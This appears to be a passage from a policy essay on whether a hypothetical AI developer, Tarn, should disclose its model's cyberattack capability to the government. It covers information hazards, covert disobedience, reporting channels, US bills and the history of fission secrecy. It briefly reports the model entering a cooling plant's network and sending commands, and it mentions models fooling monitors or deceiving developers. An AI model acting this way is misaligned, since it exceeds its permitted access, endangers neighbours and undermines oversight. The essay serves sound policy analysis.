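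Heisenberg's remarks that night support both readings. He said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to work on a reactor and not a bomb. He also said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists had convinced the education minister that they had definite proof "that it could be done". But he said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men to build it. That last remark sounds more like fear of promising too much than an objection to the weapon.

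Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, argue that Weizsäcker was inventing an excuse. In 1940 he had suggested to the army's weapons bureau that a substance made in reactors could fuel a bomb, and Heisenberg raised the same possibility in a lecture to Nazi dignitaries in February 1942. Max von Laue, the only internee who had taken no part in the uranium research, recalled in 1959 that the group had worked out its version of events over meals, led by Weizsäcker, and said he had heard no ethical argument. Laue's memory was imperfect too. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, quotes an August 1945 letter in which Laue told his son that basically none of them had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. Another internee, Erich Bagge, called Weizsäcker's claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone.

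Much of the later argument concerns Heisenberg's visit to the physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg remembered asking whether physicists on all sides might agree not to work on atomic bombs. In *Niels Bohr's letter*, a draft he never sent, Bohr remembered Heisenberg giving the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* cautions that Bohr wrote all his drafts and notes at least sixteen years after the event. The meeting is weak evidence about withholding because it concerns what Heisenberg told Bohr rather than what he hid from Berlin.

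Scholars who reject the moral explanation disagree about what should replace it. In an exchange of letters with Powers, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg had miscalculated how much uranium a bomb needed and how long it would take to make plutonium. The Farm Hall recordings give this some support. Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would take about a ton of uranium-235, many times the true figure, and admitted that he had never worked it out properly. Gottstein denies that scruples, sabotage or incompetence had anything to do with the outcome, arguing that a bomb would have cost too much and come too late to win the war. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, blames poor coordination, low priority, infighting and Allied attacks.

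The evidence therefore shows only that Heisenberg and some of his colleagues were probably relieved not to be building a bomb, and that they did not press for one. But they told their government that a bomb was possible and roughly how to build one, and no known document shows Heisenberg concealing an ability he had. Jungk himself wrote in 1990 that he had helped to spread a myth.

Even if German physicists had deliberately held back, as the myth claims, Germany's enemies could not have seen it and would not have been reassured. Walker argues that without credible reports of a German uranium project, the United States would hardly have invested so much in its own bomb. Reed adds that if Heisenberg had sent word that the Germans were not building a bomb, the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation. A developer that quietly shelves a dangerous capability has the same problem,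 because competitors will assume the work continues.

### When true information is the danger

The modern argument takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes several ways true information can cause harm. Three of them apply to Tarn. The two software flaws are a data hazard because an attacker could use the details directly. The news that a model can find such flaws is an idea hazard because knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. Naming this make of controller creates an attention hazard because an adversary with thousands of possible targets learns which one to examine.

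These hazards are not equally serious. Other models have already attacked industrial controllers in published tests, so foreign and domestic officials would learn little from the news that Tarn's capability exists, but a great deal from the flaws themselves. Information hazards are therefore a stronger reason to keep a method secret than to keep a capability's existence secret.

Bostrom also describes a danger that exists even when the present government is trustworthy. An administration may build a surveillance database and use it well, but a later one will inherit it and could misuse it. Tarn's report would likewise remain in government files after the officials who received it had left. This may be the best reason for a developer in a healthy democracy to hesitate before reporting a capability. But the same reasoning applies to almost anything a government knows, including what people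 need it to know about epidemics and poisons.

Bostrom's paper does not by itself justify concealment. He sets out to catalogue the harms of information, not to weigh them against its benefits, and says that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing. He warns that clumsy suppression can convince an adversary that an idea is valuable, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. "Secrecy breeds corruption", he writes. He had government insiders in mind, but the warning applies equally to a company whose directors alone know about a weakness in the water supply. One of his alternatives to secrecy is to do less research that produces dangerous information, which Tarn could still do by deciding not to raise the attack's success rate from eight in ten to ten in ten.

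### Hidden disobedience

John Rawls, in section 56 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished two ways of disobeying the law for reasons of conscience. In conscientious refusal, someone declines to follow a direct order and the authorities know it, as when a pacifist will not join the army. In conscientious evasion, the person hides the disobedience. Rawls's example was secretly breaking a law that required people to return fugitive slaves. He said very little about when evasion is justified, but the example shows why someone might choose it, since a family that announced it was hiding a fugitive would have failed to protect him.

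Tarn's silence is not evasion in Rawls's sense as long as no law requires Tarn to speak. It would become evasion if Congress passed Moran's reporting bill.

Secrecy of this kind fails a moral test that Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person could not openly admit the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. Tarn's principle would be that developers should hide dangerous capabilities from officials they distrust. If developers announced this principle, legislators would send inspectors and the hiding would fail. The residents who went without a warning could also reasonably object that they had never agreed to the principle.

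A defender can answer that the test condemns too much. Kant himself used it against all rebellion, because conspirators cannot announce their plans, so it would also count against the people who plotted to kill Hitler in July 1944. A defender can also distinguish between making a rule public and making each use of it public. A legislature can openly allow unmarked police cars without publishing where they are, and it could openly allow developers to delay a report in defined circumstances and account for the delay afterwards. This second answer is good in principle, but until a legislature makes such a rule, Tarn would be giving itself permission.

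Kimberley Brownlee defends more covert disobedience than Rawls's followers usually accept. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), she argues that people who break a law in protest need not give advance notice, because it may let the authorities stop them. But she also thinks a conviction is sincere only if the person is willing to communicate it and to take risks in doing so. Her view could support Tarn in hiding the result for some months and then explaining itself in public, but not in hiding it permanently to avoid the consequences.

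Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that the duties people usually cite as reasons to obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue others from danger, can sometimes require breaking it, even covertly. Someone who shelters migrants from unjust treatment may have to do so secretly, because announcing the rescue would end it. If Tarn's silence protected a foreign city from an attack on its water, Delmas's reasoning would give it some support.

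But the comparison is weaker than it looks. People who shelter a fugitive take most of the risk themselves and gain no power over anyone. Tarn would put much of the risk on utilities and their customers, who would get no warning, and it alone would know how to cut off their water.

### What a defender of silence would have to show

A careful defender would need at least five conditions:

- The misuse that Tarn fears would be grave, such as mass deaths or lasting repression. An unwelcome contract or a damaged launch would not be enough.
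- Tarn has good evidence about this government, including what its officials have done with similar capabilities and whether courts can still restrain them. The fact that governments have often abused power is too general.
- No safer recipient could act on the warning. Before staying silent, Tarn would have to consider the manufacturer, a civilian agency, a court and a congressional committee.
- Tarn tells no lies, including misleading half-truths. If an official asks about the capability, Tarn must answer or openly decline to, so silence may last only until somebody asks the right question.
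- The silence has a time limit. Tarn should write down its reasons and an end date, return to the decision whenever a competitor gets closer, and account for it afterwards.

In the United States today, Tarn would find it hardest to meet the requirement that no safer recipient exists. The manufacturer can repair the flaws without learning anything about Tarn's model, and Tarn can tell members of Congress what the model does without giving them the method. If the government had captured every such body, Tarn would come much closer to meeting the conditions, but officials would also be more likely to search Tarn's offices and punish its staff.

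### An illustration with invented numbers

Even when all five conditions hold, silence may do more harm than good. A simple inequality shows what the answer depends on. Silence beats telling only if

T × (p × h − d) > C

where

- T is the number of months until others find the capability;
- p is the chance that the state misuses it if Tarn tells;
- h is the harm each month if the state does misuse it;
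- d is the defensive gain each month from telling;
- C is the fixed cost of concealment, such as lost trust when the truth comes out and the damage if an employee goes to the press.

If Tarn tells the government, it can expect misuse to cause p × h of harm each month, while better defence prevents d. Keeping the secret therefore avoids a net harm of p × h − d each month, as long as only Tarn knows it. For secrecy to be justified, the total over T months must be greater than C.

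Suppose that p is 5%, h is 200 units of harm, d is 6 and C is 20. The expected harm from misuse is 10 units a month, so silence gains 10 − 6 = 4 units a month before subtracting C. If others will find the capability in four months, silence gains 16 units, which is less than C, so it is not worthwhile. If they need twelve months, it gains 48 units and is worthwhile. The break-even point is five months. In the earlier example of Tarn's first week, a competitor released a similar model on day 21, and by then silence would have gained fewer than 3 units.

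The result is very sensitive to p, as the table shows with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance of state misuse (p) | Monthly value of silence | Silence wins if others need more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | It never wins |
| 4% | 2 | 10 months |
| 5% | 4 | 5 months |
| 10% | 14 | About 6 weeks |

The inequality omits the main benefit of telling the government, which comes after others acquire the capability, because utilities warned early will have repaired their controllers by then. If that head start is worth 30 units, the gain from silence must exceed 50 units, and even twelve months at 5% is no longer enough. Repairs also leave the state with less to misuse, which lowers h. However, the inequality also omits a harm that favours silence, since a government may keep misusing what it learned after T months have passed.

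Tarn should also count only the misuse that its report would make possible. If the government's own hackers would soon have found the same flaws, p is lower than Tarn's general distrust of officials suggests. There is some evidence about T in the history of fission research, and some about p in governments' record with other people's secrets. But nobody can estimate the chance of state misuse to within two percentage points, and in this example a two-point change is enough to turn silence from never worthwhile to worthwhile after five months.

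## The case for disclosure through protected channels

The chance that officials will misuse a report depends partly on the law. In the illustration with invented numbers, lowering that chance from 5% to 3% removed the monthly gain from silence, and a well-written statute might achieve a similar reduction. Supporters of protected channels think developers should tell the state about dangerous capabilities, but they want the law to specify who receives the report, what the recipients may use it for, and what the reporter risks by sending it. Under such a law, Tarn would not have to guess which officials to trust, and those officials could not pass its report to whoever asked.

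### From finder to defender

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, worked out the fullest version of this idea after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They borrowed from the way security researchers report software flaws, privately and to someone who can fix them, before the public hears. Their scheme has "finders" who discover a capability, a "coordinator" who receives the reports, and "defenders" who act on them. Tarn's discovery would go through it like this:

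1. Tarn's test team reports the eight-in-ten result to the coordinator, a small federal office. An outside evaluator or a whistleblower could also report it.
2. The coordinator's staff judge how serious and credible the report is and decide which agency should have it.
3. They pass it to the lead agency for that type of danger, which heads a standing group of agencies, companies and outside experts. For cyberattacks the lead would be CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
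4. CISA checks the result. If it is alarming, CISA takes it to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Tarn meanwhile tightens security around the model.
5. Over the following months, Tarn and the agencies responsible for water, power and other infrastructure use the model to find more flaws and repair them.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a very similar scenario, in which an adversary builds a comparable model a year later, attacks American infrastructure and achieves almost nothing. A year is a generous estimate, since Tarn's competitor arrived on day 21. They acknowledge that the scheme works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

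The coordinator would need an estimated 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. The cost is therefore not a serious obstacle, but deciding where to house the office is harder.

### Who should receive the report

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious agency to host the coordinator. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had experience receiving such reports under Biden's order. The AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce, had the technical staff, and companies might be more candid with it because it was not a regulator. CISA already exchanged threat information with industry, and the Energy Department had classified laboratories for testing.

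*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists design questions drawn from nine safety-critical industries, including the choice between a regulator and a body that cannot punish. A regulator can demand answers, but a company that fears a fine has reason to tell it as little as possible.

An intelligence agency is best placed to find out whether a foreign service already uses Tarn's two flaws, but it also has the most use for a secret way into foreign waterworks. The cyberattack group that O'Brien and colleagues outline consists of CISA and offices in the Energy and Treasury Departments, with no intelligence agency. The administration instead included the NSA among the recipients in its October guidance and has a Department of War official designing its reporting channel.

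Keeping intelligence agencies out would make it harder for CISA to learn whether anyone is exploiting the flaws, because it would have to ask those agencies. To search their records, the agencies would need to know what traces the attack leaves. CISA could send them a description of the traces and withhold the attack itself, but a skilled analyst might work out the attack from the description.

Members of Congress can notice when an agency buries a report or misuses it, although they cannot repair a controller themselves. Sending the full technical file to every interested committee would give thieves more places to steal it from. It would be better for the developer to send the file to a civilian coordinator and, on the same day, send a short notice to designated committees in both chambers. The notice would name the capability and list every agency that holds the details.

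Otherwise, Tarn's competitors might learn of the capability before any of these bodies do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. It was unclear how they used the agreement in practice.

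### When the duty begins

A law can require a report when a model reaches a certain capability, or after an accident or near-miss. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research group GovAI, focuses on accidents and near-misses. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules did not require an independent investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers.

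Kara recommends that reporting laws cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators should examine serious cases. The law should specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to tell whose agent carried out an attack. Developers should then have to plan repairs, and someone should check that they carry them out, a step that is easy to neglect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

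The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited than mandatory ones to near-misses and other lesser warnings. Its members have an interest in this view because they would have to do the reporting, but it has some merit. If Tarn had to file a report on every anomaly, its managers might define "anomaly" narrowly or stop looking for them. International aviation rules address this problem. They require investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes.

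Even Kara's broader rules would cover only half of what Tarn knows. They would cover the model's entry into the cooling plant but not the eight-in-ten result, since nothing went wrong in that test. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has a similar gap. It would treat frontier AI as "security-critical", like aviation and civilian nuclear power, and require incident reports, but only after deployment.

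A law that covers the test result needs a capability threshold, and thresholds are hard to define. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Two officials may both call a capability "high" risk when one means ten expected deaths and the other means a thousand. If the threshold is vague, companies afraid of penalties may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Others may withhold reports because they cannot tell whether a safe harbour covers them.

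O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting CISA's method for sorting software flaws into classes such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", based on factors like how much harm an attack could do and how easily an attacker could automate it. Tarn's result would presumably be an "Act". But a model that improved gradually, from five successes in ten to six and then seven, might never make a jump large enough to prompt anyone to report it.

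Regular reports would help reveal gradual improvement. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report internal models' benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The benchmarks they name measure skill at AI research and programming, but they also want developers to report any area, such as cyberattack, where an internal model is well ahead of public ones. Tarn would have to mention its cyberattack result, though possibly three months late. A sensible statute would therefore combine scheduled reports with a duty to report control incidents and capabilities above the threshold immediately, and leave lesser near-misses to a voluntary channel.

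### What goes into the report, and where it may go

Officials can protect the water supply without knowing how Tarn built its model. The report O'Brien and colleagues envisage would identify the model and its developer, list every test for dangerous capabilities with its results, describe the safeguards and response plans, and give the amount and location of the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing model.

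Those exclusions protect Tarn's trade secrets better than they protect foreign waterworks, because they don't cover the two software flaws, which would be the most dangerous part of the file. Tarn could report the flaws separately to the manufacturer and to the CISA staff handling the repair, and give the coordinator only the score and the test conditions.

Charnock and colleagues would have officials ask more about how the company uses its model, including how long the model runs without a person steering it, what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make it fool its own monitors. Officials would learn more from the answers than from the attack score about the likelihood of another excursion like the one into the cooling plant. Charnock and colleagues admit that keeping the sensitive answers from the public cannot remove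 the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

To limit onward sharing, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator withhold some details, such as the testers' names, and that trade secrets be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If Congress passed no reporting law, agencies could offer developers the information-sharing contracts that the Department of Homeland Security already uses. Under such a contract, Tarn would promise a complete and accurate report, and the agency would promise to keep it confidential and use it only for the agreed purposes, "to the extent this is legally feasible".

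A statute would bind officials more firmly than a contract with that exception. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a partial model. It covers information that companies volunteer to the federal government about weaknesses in facilities such as pipelines and power stations. If a company makes a submission in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil suit, and an official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison. The Act makes exceptions for criminal investigations and for Congress. A version for AI should also explicitly bar agencies from using a report to prepare an attack.

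### Forgiving the reporter and punishing the liar

Safe harbours differ in whether they protect a company's report or its conduct. Suppose a pipe bursts in a neighbour's building because Tarn's model sent commands to the cooling plant. If the law protects only the report, the neighbour cannot use Tarn's letter to CISA in court but can sue on other evidence. If it protects the conduct, Tarn avoids the penalty for a badly isolated test network because it reported the incident. Protecting conduct encourages more reports, but a careless company could use it to gain immunity.

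O'Brien and colleagues want to protect developers from regulatory liability, leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation. Protecting reputations goes too far, because customers and neighbours have good reason to think less of a company whose models repeatedly escape. Kara proposes only pilot schemes to test whether immunity produces reports that officials would not otherwise receive.

Employees need protection as well. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies' staff had no whistleblower protection and that many had signed nondisclosure agreements. California's SB 53 has since protected some of them. O'Brien and colleagues also want whistleblower hotlines to be staffed by people who understand AI. If Tarn's directors decided to stay silent, an engineer could call such a hotline and reach someone who could judge whether eight in ten was alarming.

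Forgiving companies that report honestly is easier to defend if dishonest ones face penalties. O'Brien and colleagues call for sanctions against companies that fail to report or report inaccurately, and for some way to check compliance. Few governments have gone that far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting a serious incident and a consequence for missing it. Two of them originated in the EU.

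Tarn could obey a ban on false statements and still report only the tests of its safeguarded model. A duty to list every relevant test would prevent this, because leaving out the eight-in-ten result would make the list false. Penalties should apply only to companies that knowingly or recklessly mislead officials. If Tarn could be fined for an honest mistake, its engineers would repeat the test for weeks before telling anyone.

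### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had three major frontier AI bills to consider. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the FRONTIER Act in July with sponsors from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican in the House published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

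Anthropic has also written a draft, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises its terms.

| Proposal | What officials would learn | Who tells whom | What the government could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Results of outside evaluations | Independent verifiers tell a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
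| MONITOR Act | Results of outside evaluations before release | Independent verifiers tell a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse approval, without which the developer may not release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | What government evaluators find before internal or external deployment | Evaluators placed inside companies tell the Commerce Department | Block a release, order an emergency halt, limit how fast capabilities grow |
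| Anthropic's draft | That a model could cause $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay, tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the release |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about Tarn's discovery, because government evaluators would test the model before Tarn's engineers could use it. MONITOR requires approval only at release, so it would not cover a model in internal deployment. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would examine the company periodically and might well find the attack. But the 72-hour period starts when their assessment ends, so if Tarn made the discovery a week after they left, the period would not start until they had returned and finished another assessment.

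The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the longer draft from which the bill came, notes that an incident could be reportable under that draft without causing actual harm, while most of the state categories require harm. The draft also dropped the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

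A serious criticism of Anthropic's threshold is that it determines both when evaluators must report and when the government may intervene. Officials need to hear about many capabilities that do not justify stopping a release, including some that look minor until an intelligence agency adds what it knows. TechSpot makes a less serious criticism, mocking the threshold because a model able to kill 49 people would apparently be acceptable, but the same objection applies to any numerical threshold.

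Anthropic's draft restrains the government in one respect. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or use, and it would have to persuade a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after its dispute with the Department of War. But the rule limits the power to stop a model, and Tarn worries about officials who want to use one. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills on testing, blocking powers, liability and timing, but not on limits to what officials may do with the results. Any of these proposals would protect Tarn's secrets better with a clause on permitted uses.

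Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would not take effect until 18 months later, though the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Meanwhile, the White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

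### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

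The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous situations. They were wary because the FAA could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which knew about aviation and could not punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its analysts read each report, call the sender if something is unclear, remove identifying details, and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

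The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. The protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached. The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter it promised to protect. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and researchers can't calculate from voluntary reports how common it is, but they can see which mistakes recur.

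This is good evidence for an independent recipient and a safe harbour with a deadline and firm exceptions. It would apply best to Tarn's engineers, who, like pilots, fear for their careers. It applies less well to Tarn itself. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the developer's name from a report about an unreleased model would hide very little. NASA can also publish what it learns, because reports of problems such as a confusing approach chart are of little use to an attacker. Tarn wants protection from punishment, as pilots did, but it also wants to protect a foreign city from the people who read its report, which NASA has never had to do.

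### Cryptographers and the NSA

The NSA once ran a voluntary channel for knowledge with military uses. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after he and his university protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks with academics.

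In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a trial of voluntary review. Researchers would send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. Researchers who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee that included outsiders, and could still publish regardless of the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its report.

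The agency objected to few papers, and academic cryptography flourished. Congress never imposed the compulsory review that researchers had feared. The voluntary scheme may have helped prevent this, but it is hard to know how much, because researchers could ignore the scheme.

Companies were less free to do so. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. If Tarn sold its models to the government, it might find a similar request just as hard to refuse.

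The cryptographers' scheme is a poor model for protecting Tarn's report because it restrained authors but placed no matching limits on the NSA. The agency could use whatever it learned from a paper, and it had a professional interest in other people's codes staying weak. That mattered less for papers that would soon be public. Tarn's report might stay secret for years, and an agency that collected unrepaired flaws could use them throughout that time. The scheme's most useful feature is the advisory committee, which let researchers appeal to someone other than the NSA.

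### When an emergency lifts the limits

Critics of protected channels argue that governments can release themselves from their promises. For example, people answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, which Congress suspended in March 1942 for the duration of the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living around Washington.

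A limit on the use of Tarn's report could disappear in the same way, or through a secret legal opinion that Congress never sees. Officials could also ignore the limit. Tarn would be unlikely to find out. If pumps failed in a foreign city, Tarn could not easily show that the attackers had started from its report rather than their own research.

A defender of the channel can reply that the safest limits do not depend on anyone keeping a promise, because officials cannot misuse weights or methods they never received. A fix from the manufacturer also protects utilities everywhere it sells the controller, including the cities Tarn is worried about. Some utilities will install it late, but an official who opens the file in an emergency two years later will find much less to use in it.

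The legal limits can also help if lifting them leaves a record. The 1942 waiver, for example, took an act of Congress. A statute could require a judge's order for any new use of a report, with notice to the designated committees within days. Officials would then need other people's cooperation to depart from the limits.

This reply is weakest against officials who act quickly and in secret. They could use the flaws before the fix was ready, or ask the manufacturer to delay it. Agencies already make a similar choice when they decide, through an "equities" process, whether to keep a software flaw secret for their own operations. Tarn can make it harder for officials to do either by telling the manufacturer and the coordinator on the same day, and telling each that the other knows.

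## Whether secrecy lasts: the record of fission research

The case for silence depends heavily on how long a developer can expect to be the only one who knows. The best historical evidence comes from nuclear physics. From 1939, a group of physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, from Nazi Germany, at first without legal or government backing. They took their results to their own governments, sometimes before officials showed any interest, so the episode is good evidence about how secrecy among independent researchers holds or fails, but it is not a precedent for hiding a capability from one's own state.

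### The patent and the pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, struck a nucleus and released two more neutrons, each could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later shared it with the British government by assigning it to the Admiralty, which could keep it secret under a 1907 law on inventions with military uses. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats the patent as Szilard's attempt to control how people used the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021) on American nuclear secrecy, suggests that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and mainly wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for research.

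Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and in December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

Szilard then asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, to keep the subject quiet. In his "Reminiscences", published in *The Intellectual Migration* (Fleming and Bailyn, 1969), he recalls that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

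On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group. The surviving letters of Joliot and Szilard show that this approach was tentative. Szilard warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", said that American physicists were discussing whether to withhold results, and promised a cable if they decided anything. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when the Paris group reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

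Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to delay publication. Fermi thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision.

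On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan but doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

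Joliot-Curie refused. His group first cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in February. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect. In his final cable, Joliot-Curie said that he favoured publishing now. He explained in a letter of 19 April that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it would have to include every laboratory capable of the work. His group had little reason to believe that two refugees at the edge of American physics could hold all the others to one. According to Weart, the group also believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding, and thought that a bomb was many years away.

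George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish as well, partly because Rabi had visited Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew the results. Rabi concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, and Goldhaber had kept his promise. Both Paris and Columbia thus published partly because they were wrong about what others knew. People keeping a secret are prone to this mistake because they can't ask around to find out how far it has spread.

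### What the April paper set off

The pact had failed, and on 22 April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is high enough to make a chain reaction plausible. One of the first effects was that German scientists alerted their government. Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

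It is harder to say how long a delay the pact would have caused. Hahn and Strassmann had published the discovery of fission in a German journal, and Columbia had reached the next step at almost the same time as Paris. A capable German laboratory could probably have counted the neutrons within months. But in 1939, even a few months' delay would have meant that those letters reached officials during a war, when a new project had to compete with more urgent ones.

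### How Breit's committee succeeded a year later

After September 1939, scientists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. Szilard withheld his own paper, in which he calculated that a uranium-graphite reactor would probably work, and persuaded a graduate student to withhold his thesis. Szilard also asked the federal government to organise secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

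A month later Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard an unpublished paper. Turner had noticed that neutrons in a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element that might itself split. The element was plutonium, later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Turner agreed to delay his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Turner's paper could have shown them the connection, but it was secret.

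By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official account of the bomb project, describes the procedure. When a journal editor had doubts about a paper, he sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small subcommittee and told the editor whether to print it. The scheme was entirely voluntary, but within weeks it had stopped the publication of sensitive American papers on fission.

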